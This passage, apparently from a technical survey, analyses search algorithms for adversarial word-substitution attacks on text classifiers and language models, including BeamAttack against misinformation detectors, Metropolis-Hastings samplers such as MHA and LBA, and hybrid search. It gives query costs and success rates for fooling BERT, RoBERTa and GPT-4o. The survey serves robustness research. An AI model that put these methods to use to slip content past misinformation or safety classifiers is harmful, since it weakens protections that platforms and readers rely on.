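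Zhao and colleagues fix this by keeping every earlier beam. After each word, their search adds the best b new sentences to those it has already kept, including the original, so a later edit can start from a sentence without the earlier edits. Zhu, Zhao and Wu's BeamAttack is stricter and keeps only the best b sentences from the old beam and the new sentences combined. If every substitute for a word lowers the score, the word stays unchanged.

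The two repairs behave differently on the constructed example. Suppose the search handles the first word and then the second, with a width of two:

| Version | Sentences kept after the first word | Best final score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10, 20 | 0.60 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10, 20, 00 | 0.60 |
| BeamAttack | 10, 00 | 0.35 |

In BeamAttack's version, the original sentence (0.20) replaces 20 (0.15), which was the only way to reach 22. Letting old sentences compete protects the search from harmful edits, but it also removes edits that look harmful at first but help later. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by giving the old sentences extra places, so the pool grows with every word.

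In tests on sentence-length film reviews and on Yelp, Zhao and colleagues' search with a width of one succeeded more often than plain beam search with a width of six. Comparing the two by width overstates the efficiency of Zhao's search, because its pool keeps old sentences and grows from one at the first word to ten at the tenth. If ten words have six substitutes each, an attack that reaches the last word scores 330 sentences with either search. For short texts, the result still shows that keeping old sentences is a better use of about the same number of queries. With more words to change, the growing pool requires more queries than plain search with a width of six.

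For long texts, Zhao and colleagues save queries by not ranking the words. In each round, they run plain beam search with one synonym for every word, starting with the most similar. They switch to the larger pool only if that fails.

They compared their attack with particle swarm on 1,000 texts per dataset, using the same lists of synonyms for both and counting an attack as failed if it changed more than 25% of the words. These are the results against BERT:

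| Dataset | Average length of a text | Success, particle swarm | Success, Zhao and colleagues | Queries, particle swarm | Queries, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 234 words | 99.8% | 100% | 5,246 | 1,313 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 words | 94.9% | 94.4% | 4,295 | 1,634 |
| Film review sentences | 17 words | 90.9% | 91.6% | 392 | 403 |
| Textual entailment | 8 words | 78.4% | 79.7% | 329 | 389 |

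The attack takes much less computation than particle swarm on long texts and slightly more on short ones, and their success rates are within about a percentage point of each other. It changed more words than particle swarm on all four datasets, for example 12.1% against 9.6% on entailment. This differs from Yoo and colleagues' finding that beam search changes the fewest words, probably because Zhao and colleagues go through the words in a fixed order or take synonyms in order of similarity, and don't compare every possible edit at each step.

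Zhu and colleagues tested BeamAttack at several widths, attacking a BERT classifier on film reviews:

| Width | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 15.5% | 101 |
| 2 | 90.6% | 15.3% | 150 |
| 5 | 91.6% | 15.1% | 313 |
| 7 | 92.3% | 15.1% | 411 |
| 10 | 92.6% | 15.1% | 516 |

Nearly half of the gain comes from keeping two sentences instead of one. Zhu and colleagues don't state which substitutes they used in this test, but their success rate and number of queries at a width of one match those in their test with word vectors alone, so a wider beam can be compared with a longer list of substitutes. Adding BERT's suggestions raised the success rate by 6.3 points with 39 more queries, while widening the beam from one to ten raised it by 3.6 points with 415 more. With both changes, the success rate was 97.9%, at 650 queries.

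Zhu and colleagues' main comparison is less informative. BeamAttack fooled BERT on 97.9% of film reviews with 650 queries, while particle swarm fooled it on 92.5% with 5,125. But particle swarm used a different source of substitutes, so the gap could come from the words as much as from the search. Yoo and colleagues advise against comparing published attacks directly for this reason, and TextAttack's *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples* repeats the advice. Zhu and colleagues also don't report a test of BeamAttack without the merging step, so that step's contribution is unknown.

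### BeamAttack on misinformation classifiers

Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed recent test of beam search on text in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. They attacked classifiers for five tasks: spotting unreliable news by its style, checking facts, and detecting propaganda, Twitter rumours and COVID-19 misinformation. For each task, they attacked a small recurrent network, BERT and an adversarially trained RoBERTa classifier.

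Like BeamAttack, their search handles words in order of importance and takes substitutes from a masked language model, but it can also delete a word or leave it unchanged. Leaving a word unchanged has much the same effect as merging the old beam into the new one. The search continues after the first success, collecting several adversarial examples, usually ten, and returns the one closest in meaning to the original according to BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity.

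Fazla and colleagues tried two ways of ranking the words. The usual one masks each word and measures how far the model's output for the correct label falls. The other, LIME, makes hundreds of altered copies of the text and fits a simple linear model to the victim model's outputs, which gives each word a weight. LIME was better in only a few cases and needed many more queries. On the rumours task with BERT, the attack succeeded on 70% of texts with 16,343 queries using LIME, and on 90% with 5,947 queries using masking. They chose LIME for three of the 15 combinations of task and model.

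The table compares their attack with BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words greedily, on the adversarially trained RoBERTa classifiers:

| Task | Success, BERT-ATTACK | Success, beam search | Queries, BERT-ATTACK | Queries, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News style | 67% | 100% | 1,782 | 4,597 |
| Propaganda | 32% | 97% | 118 | 10,287 |
| Fact checking | 79% | 100% | 164 | 499 |
| Rumours | 41% | 87% | 952 | 15,458 |
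| COVID-19 | 68% | 100% | 198 | 6,491 |

Adversarial training made the classifiers much harder to fool with an attack that used little compute, but helped far less against one that used a lot. Beam width alone can't explain a gap this large, since Yoo and colleagues found gains of a few points when both searches used the same substitutes. Fazla and colleagues also allowed deletions and chose the settings separately for each task and model, with beam widths from 10 to 60 and between 10 and 80 substitutes per word. They claim a success rate above 99% in their summary, but their analysis gives an overall rate of 97.16%, and the rate against BERT on the rumour task was 80%.

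They tested different beam widths on 30 propaganda texts, increasing the number of substitutes along with the width. At a width of 10, the attack succeeded on 93% of texts with 531 queries each. At 20, it succeeded on all of them with 1,334 queries each, so a wider beam could only improve the quality of the examples. Their combined score, which multiplies success by similarity in meaning and in spelling, rose from 0.47 at a width of 20 to 0.55 at 100, which took 16,500 queries. They chose a width of 60 as a compromise.

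Human judges rated the examples from this attack much lower than the automatic measures did. In a shared evaluation of several teams' attacks, they found that only 7% of its examples kept the original meaning. They marked 63% as changed in meaning and 30% as nonsense, the worst result of any team. All the judged examples came from the fact-checking task and 96% targeted RoBERTa, a combination for which BLEURT had given an average similarity of 0.84. One edit changed "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" to "stopped being pants".

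The likely cause is that the search ranks sentences only by how far they move the classifier. BLEURT is used to compare meaning only at the end, when it picks among the examples the search found. The masked model doesn't ensure that meaning is preserved either, so the search often chose words that strongly affect the classifier by themselves. It inserted "facts" in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488. Such edits expose a weakness in the classifiers, which apparently rely on single words. But in fact checking, they are especially likely to change the correct label too, because it depends on exactly what the sentence claims.

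Fazla and colleagues partly blame the wide beam for the incoherent edits. Their own test doesn't clearly support this, since automatic similarity scores rose slightly as the beam widened, though nobody checked those examples by hand. Such a wide beam was probably unnecessary anyway. Their attack on a RoBERTa fact checker used a beam of 60 and 80 substitutes per word, and took 499 queries. In a smaller test, a beam of 10 with 20 substitutes also succeeded on every text, with almost the same combined score and only 112 queries. They suggest filtering the substitutes by similarity and, as SHARP does, scoring meaning at every step.

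## Metropolis-Hastings sampling

Beam search always builds on the highest-scoring sentences it has found, so it misses adversarial examples that can only be reached through an edit that lowers the score at first. Metropolis-Hastings sampling can reach them because it keeps one sentence at a time, proposes a random edit to it, and sometimes accepts the edit even though the score falls. Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues introduced the method in 1953 for calculations in physics, and W. K. Hastings generalised it in 1970. Its purpose was to draw samples from a probability distribution, not to find the distribution's highest point.

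### The acceptance rule

Let π(x) be the score of a sentence x. The proposal is the edited sentence x′ that the sampler suggests as its next state, and g(x′ | x) is the probability of suggesting x′ when the current sentence is x. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a proposal x′.
2. Compute the acceptance probability, α(x′ | x) = min{1, [π(x′) · g(x | x′)] / [π(x) · g(x′ | x)]}.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below α, move to x′. Otherwise stay at x for another step.

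If the sampler is as likely to propose x′ from x as x from x′, the two g terms cancel. It then accepts every proposal with a higher score, and accepts a lower-scoring one with probability equal to the new score divided by the old. A proposal that lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.4 has an 80% chance of being accepted.

The g terms correct for the sampler proposing some changes more often than their reverses. If it proposes changing "kept" to "are" ten times as often as the reverse, it would visit the sentence with "are" too often without a correction, so the rule divides that move's acceptance ratio by ten. If the sampler can never propose the reverse move, g(x | x′) is zero and so is the acceptance probability.

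Under this rule, the share of steps the sampler spends at each sentence converges to that sentence's score divided by the sum of all scores. These shares are the stationary distribution. They stay constant because, once the sampler visits sentences in these proportions, it moves from x to x′ as often as from x′ to x. Convergence requires that the sampler can get from any sentence to any other and doesn't cycle through them with a fixed period. The sampler never has to compute the sum of all scores, since the rule uses only ratios.

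### A run on the nine-sentence example

In the constructed example on which narrow beams failed, the original sentence 00 scores 0.20 and the only adversarial example, 22, scores 0.60. Suppose the sampler picks one of the two positions at random and then one of the two other words for it. Each sentence then has four neighbours, and the sampler proposes each with probability 1/4. From 00 the possibilities are:

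| Proposal | Score | Acceptance probability | Chance of moving there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 1 | 25% |
| 01 | 0.25 | 1 | 25% |
| 02 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 22.5% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 18.75% |

In the remaining 8.75% of cases the sampler stays at 00. Greedy search would never choose 02 or 20, since both score less than the original, but the best sentence, 22, is one edit away from each. From either, the sampler proposes 22 with probability 1/4 and always accepts it. The chance of reaching 22 within two steps is therefore 0.225 × 0.25 + 0.1875 × 0.25, or about 10%. It rises to 33% within five steps and 58% within ten.

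However, an attacker who tried five of the eight edited sentences at random would find it 62.5% of the time, compared with 33% for five steps of sampling. The example shows how a sampler crosses a dip in the score. The method can save queries only when there are far too many sentences to try.

### Sampling and maximising

The nine scores add up to 2.53, so in the long run the sampler spends 0.60 / 2.53, or 24%, of its steps at 22. When it is at 22, it has about a one-in-three chance of leaving at the next step, because the neighbours' scores aren't much lower. If stopped at a random late step, the sampler would probably be at a worse sentence.

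In a realistic search space, the best sentence gets a much smaller share of the sampler's steps in the long run. The ten-word sentence with five substitutes per word has about 60 million versions. If their average score were 0.2 and the best scored 0.6, the sampler would be at the best one for about one step in 20 million. No attacker can run the sampler long enough to reach the long-run shares, and even then most steps would be at mediocre sentences.

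Raising every score to a power greater than 1 sharpens the distribution. With fourth powers, the long-run share of 22 rises from 24% to 77%. The sampler also becomes more reluctant to go downhill. It now accepts the step from 00 to 02 with probability 0.9^4, or 66%, and the chance of reaching 22 falls to 6% within two steps and 21% within five. A sharper target makes the sampler better at staying at a good sentence and slower to find it. (Simulated annealing, a related method for optimisation, starts with a low power and raises it gradually.)

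An attack only needs the sampler to visit one good sentence, which the program can record even if the sampler then moves away. The attack therefore depends on how soon the sampler first reaches a sentence that fools the model, and the stationary distribution gives little information about that.

### How MHA proposes edits

MHA, the attack by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, samples from a distribution whose score multiplies the probability of the sentence by the victim model's probability for the wrong label. It goes through the sentence one word per proposal, returning to the first word after the last. At each word it draws one of three operations with fixed probabilities:

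- To replace the word, it takes the 30 candidates, scores the sentence with each one in place, and draws one with a probability proportional to its score.
- To insert a word, it puts a random word into the sentence and then applies the replacement step to it.
- To delete the word, it removes it.

Each replacement or insertion takes 30 queries, one for each candidate scored. MHA makes at most 200 proposals, a limit taken from earlier work on generating sentences by sampling, so it can use up to 6,000 queries.

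On the nine-sentence example, with all three words as candidates at each position, one pass through both words reaches 22 with a probability of 14%. The sampler first moves to 20 with probability 0.15 / 0.65, and then to 22 with probability 0.60 / 0.97. Two uniform proposals reach 22 in only 10% of runs, but the pass takes four new queries instead of two, and four uniform proposals reach 22 in 26% of runs. Weighting the proposals by score probably helps more in real text, where most candidates make the sentence worse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues don't compare weighted and uniform proposals.

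### MHA's attack results

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attacked 1,000 film reviews and 500 entailment pairs that the victim models had classified correctly. These models were small networks typical of the years before BERT, with accuracies of 83.1% on film reviews and 81.1% on entailment. The baseline was a genetic attack with the same query limit.

| Task | Attack | Success rate | Queries | Perplexity | Proposals accepted |
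|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Genetic | 98.7% | 1,428 | 421 | – |
| Film reviews | Black-box MHA | 98.7% | 1,372 | 386 | 17.9% |
| Film reviews | White-box MHA | 99.9% | 748 | 375 | 34.4% |
| Entailment | Genetic | 76.8% | 972 | 834 | – |
| Entailment | Black-box MHA | 86.6% | 682 | 359 | 9.7% |
| Entailment | White-box MHA | 88.6% | 525 | 332 | 13.3% |

On film reviews, black-box MHA was no more successful than the genetic attack and used only 4% fewer queries, and only the white-box version was clearly faster. On entailment, both versions succeeded more often than the genetic attack and used far fewer queries.

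In the volunteers' fluency ranking, black-box MHA averaged 1.80, the genetic attack 1.93 and white-box MHA 2.03. With only 20 examples, these differences are too small to show which attack's text is most fluent.

The query counts also suggest that the edits came early in the reviews. At 30 queries per proposal, the white-box attack needed about 25 proposals for an average film review, and the black-box attack 46 or somewhat more, since deletions take fewer queries. Each proposal moves on by one word. If MHA starts at the first word, the average attack ended within the opening sentences of a review of more than 200 words. This is a sign that the victim model was fragile, but it does not show how MHA would do if the decisive words came late.

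### Objections to these results

The table supports Yoo and colleagues' objection that MHA had no constraint on meaning comparable to the genetic attack's. On film reviews, where MHA could not edit sentiment words or negations, black-box MHA and the genetic attack have the same success rate. On entailment, where MHA had no such restriction, its success rate is ten points higher, partly because some of its edits changed the correct answer.

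Yoo and colleagues mention in a footnote that they failed to replicate MHA's results, but they give no figures, so it isn't clear how far off they were. Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) later ran MHA as a baseline for their own sampler, with up to 1,000 proposals instead of 200. It fooled a BERT-based classifier on 79.9% of film reviews but only 41.2% of texts in a news dataset, and it fooled a small recurrent network on 91% of film reviews. The 91% figure is the closest to a replication, since the original victim was also a small recurrent network, and it falls short of the original 98.7% despite the extra proposals. But Ni and colleagues describe an MHA that gets its candidates from a masked language model, unlike the original, so they may have tested a different program.

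### Words that the sampler can't change

MHA's formulas, as printed, have an odd consequence. Its black-box candidate set depends only on the words before and after a position, not on the word that currently stands there. The set is therefore the same before and after a replacement, and so is the total by which the replacement step divides. Call this total Z. The probability of proposing x′ from x is π(x′) / Z, and the probability of proposing x from x′ is π(x) / Z, provided that the old word is in the candidate set. Putting both into the acceptance rule gives

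α = min{1, [π(x′) · π(x) / Z] / [π(x) · π(x′) / Z]} = 1

so the sampler accepts every such replacement. If the old word is not in the candidate set, the sampler could never propose it from x′. The reverse probability is zero, α is zero, and the sampler rejects every replacement.

MHA therefore can't replace a word that is outside its own candidate set. It can't delete the word either, because the reverse of a deletion is an insertion, and insertions draw on the same candidates. MHA can change the word only if changes to its neighbours bring it into the set. This problem is most likely to affect names and unusual words, since a language model rarely ranks them among its top 30 candidates.

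In white-box mode, the candidate set favours words whose vectors lie in the direction that makes the wrong answer more likely. Seen from the new sentence, the old word lies in the opposite direction, so unless the gradient has reversed in the meantime, it has a negative score and can't be among the best 30. By the printed formulas, white-box MHA should therefore reject almost every proposal, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report that it accepted 34.4% on film reviews, about twice as many as the black-box version. The program they ran probably treats the reverse move differently, for instance by always adding the current word to the candidate set.

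### SHARP's sampler

In SHARP, Zhang, Jia and colleagues use the same acceptance rule with a different score and different proposals. At each step, the sampler draws a type of edit and a word in the sentence, as SHARP's beam search does, and then draws a new word from RoBERTa's candidates. Each candidate's chance is proportional to P, the probability RoBERTa gives the sentence containing it. The stationary distribution is proportional to SHARP's full score F.

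MHA queries the victim model for every candidate before making a proposal, whereas SHARP's sampler evaluates F only for the sentence it proposes. Fifty steps of SHARP's sampler therefore take about 50 evaluations, compared with up to 500 for SHARP's beam search.

The candidates depend only on the surrounding words, so a word outside its own candidate set can't be replaced here either. This restriction matters more than in MHA if the set has 5 words, as listed in the settings, and less if it has 50, as given in the description of the method. Beam search doesn't have this restriction because it doesn't consider reverse moves.

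For a word that isn't stuck, the rule for replacements simplifies to

α = min{1, [F(x′) · P(x)] / [F(x) · P(x′)]}

Suppose a replacement leaves F unchanged. If it makes the sentence ten times as probable under RoBERTa, the sampler accepts it with a probability of 10%. If it makes the sentence less probable, the sampler always accepts it. The sampler proposes likely words more often, and the usual correction is to accept them less often, so that in the long run how often each candidate appears depends only on F.

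F guides the sampler only weakly, however, because it varies so little. During SHARP's hybrid search, the average score rises from about 0.22 to about 0.30. With symmetric proposals, a sampler at 0.30 would accept a proposal to return to 0.22 with probability 0.73, losing most of its progress. Raising F to a power, as in the nine-sentence example, would make the sampler more selective, but the published rule doesn't include this step.

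The formulas also differ for insertion and deletion. SHARP gives a deletion a transition probability of 1, since there is only one way to delete a chosen word, but divides an insertion's probability among the candidates. Suppose there are five candidates, each with a probability of 0.2. Insertion and deletion are drawn equally often, so that factor cancels. If an insertion leaves F unchanged, the acceptance ratio is 1 / 0.2 = 5, and the sampler always accepts it. If a deletion leaves F unchanged, the ratio is 0.2, and the sampler accepts it one time in five. The sampler never accepts a deletion if the deleted word is outside its candidate set.

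Over 50 steps, the sampler would propose about 12 insertions and 12 deletions. If it accepted all the insertions and a fifth of the deletions, the sentence would gain about ten words. Zhang, Jia and colleagues print five edited sentences. Three are longer than their originals, one is the same length and one is shorter. This is consistent with the sampler lengthening sentences, but it is weak evidence because there are only five examples and they come from hybrid search.

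The drift toward longer sentences comes from the target distribution, which the acceptance rule follows correctly. For every sentence there are many more that are one word longer, and F doesn't make long sentences less likely as a group, because perplexity adjusts for length. MHA's score counteracts the drift by using the probability of the whole sentence, which falls with almost every added word. With no limit on length, F probably doesn't define a stationary distribution, because the scores of ever longer sentences may not have a finite sum. These points also follow from the printed formulas, and the released program may correct for some of them.

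### Fraud's Bargain Attack

Ni, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Fraud's Bargain Attack*, built a sampler in which no word is stuck. It inserts a word with probability 0.2, substitutes one with probability 0.6 and removes one with probability 0.2. It then picks a position, favouring words whose removal most lowers the victim model's output for the correct label. For a substitution it draws the new word from a mixture of three sources:

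- with weight 0.5, the nearest neighbours of the old word in a space of word vectors
- with weight 0.4, the top suggestions of a masked language model, all equally likely
- with weight 0.1, the masked model's full distribution over the vocabulary

The last source gives every word in the vocabulary a nonzero probability, so a substitution can always be reversed. Ni and colleagues prove that the proposals can turn any text into any other by inserting all the words of the new text and then removing those of the old one. They call this property aperiodicity, but aperiodicity means that the chain doesn't cycle with a fixed period. Their proof shows instead that every sentence is reachable, which is the condition that stuck words violate.

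Fraud's Bargain Attack also addresses the imbalance between insertion and removal. When its sampler draws a removal, it carries it out only with probability 1/k, where k is the number of top candidates. This makes removing a particular word about as likely as inserting a particular word, so the two probabilities roughly cancel in the acceptance rule. But it doesn't stop sentences from growing. SHARP's sampler proposes many removals and rejects most of them, while Fraud's Bargain Attack proposes few and accepts most of them, so about as many go through but fewer sentences need scoring.

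The target distribution adds a measure of success, R, to λ times the similarity between the edited and original texts. R is one minus the victim model's probability for the correct label, capped at its value when that probability is 1/K, where K is the number of labels. Once the probability falls below 1/K, only similarity affects the score. With two labels, R reaches its cap exactly where the predicted label changes. With four, as in the news dataset, the predicted label can change while the correct label still has a probability of 0.4, and R keeps rising until that probability falls to 0.25.

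The sampler runs for a set number of steps, even after its first success, and returns the successful sentence with the fewest changes. This avoids the incomplete sentences that MHA sometimes returns.

To test the acceptance rule, Ni and colleagues also ran the same proposals without it, moving to every proposed sentence. The table gives success rates against BERT-based classifiers, with PWWS, a greedy attack that uses a synonym list, for comparison:

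| Dataset | Proposals alone | With the acceptance rule | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 21.4% | 81.9% | 76.8% |
| Emotions in short texts | 44.9% | 99.2% | 91.8% |
| Short film reviews | 52.4% | 99.3% | 93.9% |
| Long film reviews | 79.1% | 100% | 94.1% |

The acceptance rule makes a large difference, partly because an example counts as a success only if it keeps a similarity above 0.5 and changes fewer than 25% of the words. Without the rule, the sampler drifts further from the original and soon breaks these limits. The difference is smallest for long reviews, where it takes many edits to change a quarter of the words.

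Using insertions and removals as well as substitutions also helped. The standard mixture of all three fooled a small network on 93% of the news texts and changed 10.3% of the words, while substitution alone fooled it on 87% and changed 14.3%. The mixture's texts were slightly less fluent, with a perplexity of 133 compared with 110 for substitution alone.

The main drawback is that the attack is slow, taking 120 seconds per text on the emotion dataset compared with 0.7 for PWWS. Most of that time is spent producing proposals, since the version without the acceptance rule took 101 seconds. Choosing a position requires the victim model's output with each word removed, which uses many queries, but Ni and colleagues report only seconds, so the attack's efficiency is hard to compare with that of MHA or beam search. The comparison with PWWS also does not separate the effect of the search method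 from that of its larger search space, because PWWS can only substitute listed synonyms.

### Sampling the number of changed words

The Reversible Jump Attack, which Ni and colleagues tested against MHA, also samples the number of changed words. Its state records how many words differ from the original, which ones they are, and what replaced them. Each proposal either changes one more word or restores one, picking the word at random. Any substitute comes from the overlap between a masked language model's suggestions, which keep the text grammatical, and HowNet's synonyms, which keep its meaning close to the original. The acceptance rule has the usual Metropolis-Hastings form, and the score multiplies the attacked model's probability of a wrong answer by the text's similarity to the original.

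The choice between adding and restoring depends on each word's saliency, which is how much the victim model's output for the correct label falls when the word is removed. If l₁ is the total saliency of the changed words and l₂ that of the unchanged ones, the probability of restoring is

e^l₁ / (e^l₁ + e^l₂)

Because of the exponentials, the probability of restoring a word can jump from almost 0 to almost 1 when one more word is changed. Ni and colleagues illustrate saliency with the sentence "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers". The saliency of "movie" is 14.1, that of "not" is 13.1, and the total for all ten words is 50.1. If only "movie" has been changed, the probability of restoring it is below one in a billion. If "not" has been changed as well, the probability of restoring one of the two is about 99%.

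On that scale, the acceptance rule would also reject nearly every first edit, because the sampler would almost never propose undoing it. But the sampler evidently does move, so the saliencies in the formula are presumably much smaller than those in the illustration. Anyone rebuilding the attack would need to check the scale.

A second procedure, Metropolis-Hastings Modification Reduction, follows each step. It first proposes to restore some of the changed words, keeping the important ones with a higher probability. A word with a saliency of 0 has an even chance of going back to the original, and one with a saliency of 2 has a 12% chance. The acceptance rule then decides on the proposal as a whole. Next, the procedure proposes new substitutes for the words that are still changed and applies the rule again. These are the results against BERT-based classifiers:

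| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in short texts | MHA | 77.1% | 10.2% |
| Emotions in short texts | Reversible jump | 97.1% | 8.5% |
| Emotions in short texts | With modification reduction | 97.3% | 7.1% |
| Short film reviews | MHA | 84.5% | 17.2% |
| Short film reviews | Reversible jump | 96.4% | 15.3% |
| Short film reviews | With modification reduction | 98.7% | 11.2% |
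| Long film reviews | MHA | 79.9% | 6.9% |
| Long film reviews | Reversible jump | 92.1% | 5.9% |
| Long film reviews | With modification reduction | 100% | 4.3% |

The reduction step cut the share of changed words by between a sixth and more than a quarter without lowering the success rate. On news texts, Ni and colleagues also applied it to the output of five other attacks, including MHA and TextFooler, and it reduced the changes those attacks had made. It is probably the most reusable idea in the three later samplers because it works on adversarial examples from any source.

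Success rates stopped improving after about 100 steps. Ni and colleagues also retrained classifiers on the attack's output. Accuracy on unedited texts rose until adversarial examples made up roughly 30% of the training data, then fell.

The comparison with MHA doesn't isolate the sampling method, because the two attacks use different candidates and different scores. The running times are also unreliable. Both papers by this team list times of 162.4 and 414.0 seconds per text for the emotion dataset, but under different attacks. The 414.0 is for a genetic attack in the 2023 paper and for MHA in the 2024 paper, so at least one of the tables must be mislabelled.

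Some of the successes are also debatable. In one example, the attack changed "made a wonderful new friend" to "made a lovely new friend", and the classifier's confidence in the correct label fell to 0.8%. The dataset's six labels include both joy and love. If "lovely" moved the classifier from one to the other, few people would call that a serious mistake.

### Accepting before querying

All the samplers so far query the victim model to decide whether to accept a proposal, so they also query it about proposals they reject. *LBA*, published in July 2026, decides which proposals to accept without running the victim model, then queries it only about those. It is also designed for attackers who see only the model's final label and not its probabilities.

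The attack begins by replacing random words with synonyms until the label changes, then restores as many original words as it can. From then on, it edits only the positions that are still changed. At each step, it picks one of these positions, proposes another synonym and computes an acceptance probability. If the sampler accepts the proposal and the victim model still answers wrongly, the attack again tries to restore original words.

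The acceptance rule's score multiplies two terms. The first measures quality as a weighted sum of similarity to the original (weight 0.25), reduction in changed words (0.50), grammar (0.15) and perplexity (0.10), all of which the attacker can compute with its own tools. The second estimates how likely an edit at a given position is to fool the model, based on how often that position has appeared in earlier successes. The formula exponentiates these counts, so a position with five successes gets e^5, or about 148, times the weight of a position with none. After a few successes, the sampler will probably concentrate on a handful of positions, whether they were the best or just the first to work.

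LBA is only loosely a Metropolis-Hastings sampler. The guarantee about long-run shares assumes a fixed score, but LBA's score changes as the counts grow. LBA also compares the acceptance probability with a random number between 0 and β, rather than the standard 0 and 1. A β above 1 only makes the sampler move less often, but a β below 1 makes it accept some downhill moves that the standard rule would reject, which changes the long-run shares. Losing the guarantee probably matters little, since the attack records the best example it has found.

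In tests against BERT with very small budgets, it changed far fewer words than other attacks that see only the label:

| Dataset | Query budget | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, best rival | Perplexity, LBA | Perplexity, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 14.0% | 21.6% | 209 | 304 |
| Short film reviews | 150 | 12.1% | 14.4% | 194 | 208 |
| Long film reviews | 400 | 4.2% | 14.1% | 90 | 176 |
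| Long film reviews | 1,000 | 3.7% | 8.8% | 88 | 133 |

All these attacks have the same success rate because they share the random starting procedure that first changes the label. On short film reviews with 50 queries, the rate was 90.7%. The sampler improves only the quality of the examples. Its advantage shrinks as more queries are allowed, especially on short texts, where the other attacks can then improve their poor starting points.

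*LBA* also covers three large language models from before 2026, with 50 queries per short review. The random start changed GPT-4o's answer on 71.7% of reviews, LLaMA 2's on 89.6% and Vicuna's on 96.6%. For GPT-4o, LBA then needed to change 19.8% of the words, compared with 31.8% for the next best attack. Changing one word in five is still a large edit and could easily change a review's meaning.

Ten volunteers labelled 50 edited texts from each dataset, generated with the middle of the three query budgets. They gave LBA's examples the label that the attack assumed was correct 70.4% of the time on short film reviews and 90.6% on long ones. Both figures were the highest of the five attacks tested, by two or three points, but nearly 30% of the judgements on short reviews disagreed with the assumed label.

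In an experiment on short reviews, 28.8% of the accepted proposals fooled the model when the score included both the counts and the quality term, compared with 21.8% with the quality term alone. The counts therefore help somewhat, but the model still classifies most of the queried sentences correctly. Every version tested accepts proposals before querying the model, so the experiment doesn't show how many queries this order saves.

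## Hybrid search

SHARP's hybrid search combines sampling with beam search. Sampling can pass through lower-scoring sentences to reach better ones, but it leaves a good sentence nearly as easily as it finds one. A narrow beam search keeps the best sentences it has found but misses those it could reach only through lower-scoring ones. The hybrid search begins mostly with sampling steps, which are meant to find a promising region of the search space, and ends mostly with beam steps, which are meant to find the best sentence there.

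### The switching rule

At step i of n, Zhang, Jia and colleagues draw a random number uniformly between 0 and r, where r is a setting between 0 and 1. The search takes a beam step if the number is below i/n and a sampling step otherwise.

While i/n is less than r, the part of the interval below i/n makes up (i/n)/r of the whole. Once i/n reaches r, every draw falls below it. The chance of a beam step at step i is therefore

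min(1, i / (r·n))

With 50 steps, this gives:

| Step | Chance of a beam step, r = 1 | Chance of a beam step, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% |
| 25 | 50% | 100% |
| 40 | 80% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% |

The expected number of beam steps is the sum of these probabilities over all steps, or about n(1 − r/2). For n = 50, that is about 25 if r is 1 and about 38 if r is 0.5. The method therefore uses sampling for at most about half of the steps on average, and it becomes plain beam search as r approaches 0.

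Zhang, Jia and colleagues don't report what value of r they used. Their hyper-parameter table lists only the settings that all three strategies share, such as the beam width and the number of steps, and r applies to hybrid search alone. Anyone repeating the attack has to guess r or look for it in the released code.

The search samples only briefly before its first beam step. With r = 1, the chance that it has taken a beam step is 53% by step 8. With r = 0.5, the chance is 60% by step 6.

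Hybrid search also needs less computation than beam search with the same number of steps, because a sampling step scores only one or two sentences. With SHARP's settings, hybrid search scores up to about 300 sentences if r is 1 and about 400 if r is 0.5, compared with up to 500 for beam search alone.

The published description omits how a sampling step acts on a beam of two sentences, which may affect how much of the exploration lasts beyond the next beam step. The sampler might edit each sentence separately. If it accepted a worse version of one, the next beam step would rank edits of both sentences together and probably drop the worse one. Alternatively, the sampler might edit only one sentence and discard the other. A worse version would then survive because it would have no better sentence to compete with, but the search would lose a good sentence.

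### One sampling step on the nine-sentence example

In the nine-sentence example, the original sentence 00 scores 0.20, and greedy search ends at 11, which scores 0.35. The only adversarial example is 22, which scores 0.60, but reaching it from 11 requires first moving to a lower-scoring sentence. Suppose a search takes one sampling step from 00 and then one greedy step, which scores all four neighbours of the current sentence and moves to the best.

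| Sentence after the sampling step | Chance | Sentence after the greedy step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 11 |
| 01 | 25% | 11 |
| 02 | 22.5% | 22 |
| 20 | 18.75% | 22 |
| 00 (no move) | 8.75% | 10 |

Hybrid search scores five sentences, one proposal and four neighbours, and reaches 22 in about 41% of runs. Five sampling steps also score five sentences but reach 22 in only 33% of runs, and greedy search never reaches it.

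The order of the steps matters. A greedy step from 00 leads to 10, and no single edit turns 10 into 22, so a sampling step after the greedy one always fails. Taking two sampling steps before the greedy one, instead of one, raises the success rate only from 41% to 43%. Even if the sampler ran long enough to reach its stationary distribution, the rate would be 57%, compared with 24% without the greedy step. The greedy step helps because it also succeeds from any of the four sentences one edit away from 22.

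The example deliberately includes a trap, which favours a search that explores. If 22 scored 0.10 instead of 0.60, the best sentence would be 11. Two greedy steps would always find it, scoring eight sentences counting repeats. Adding a sampling step before them would raise the count to nine without improving the result. Exploring when there is no trap adds little computation here, but the example is too small to show much about the computation exploring requires.

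### The argument for exploring first

The case for hybrid search has three premises:

1. Beam search often gets stuck at local optima.
2. Sampling can get out of them.
3. Sampling early and using beam search late works better than using either alone.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues state that beam search commonly gets stuck but don't measure how often. On sentiment classifiers, greedy search misses known adversarial examples fairly often on long texts and rarely on short ones. Nobody has measured this for parsers.

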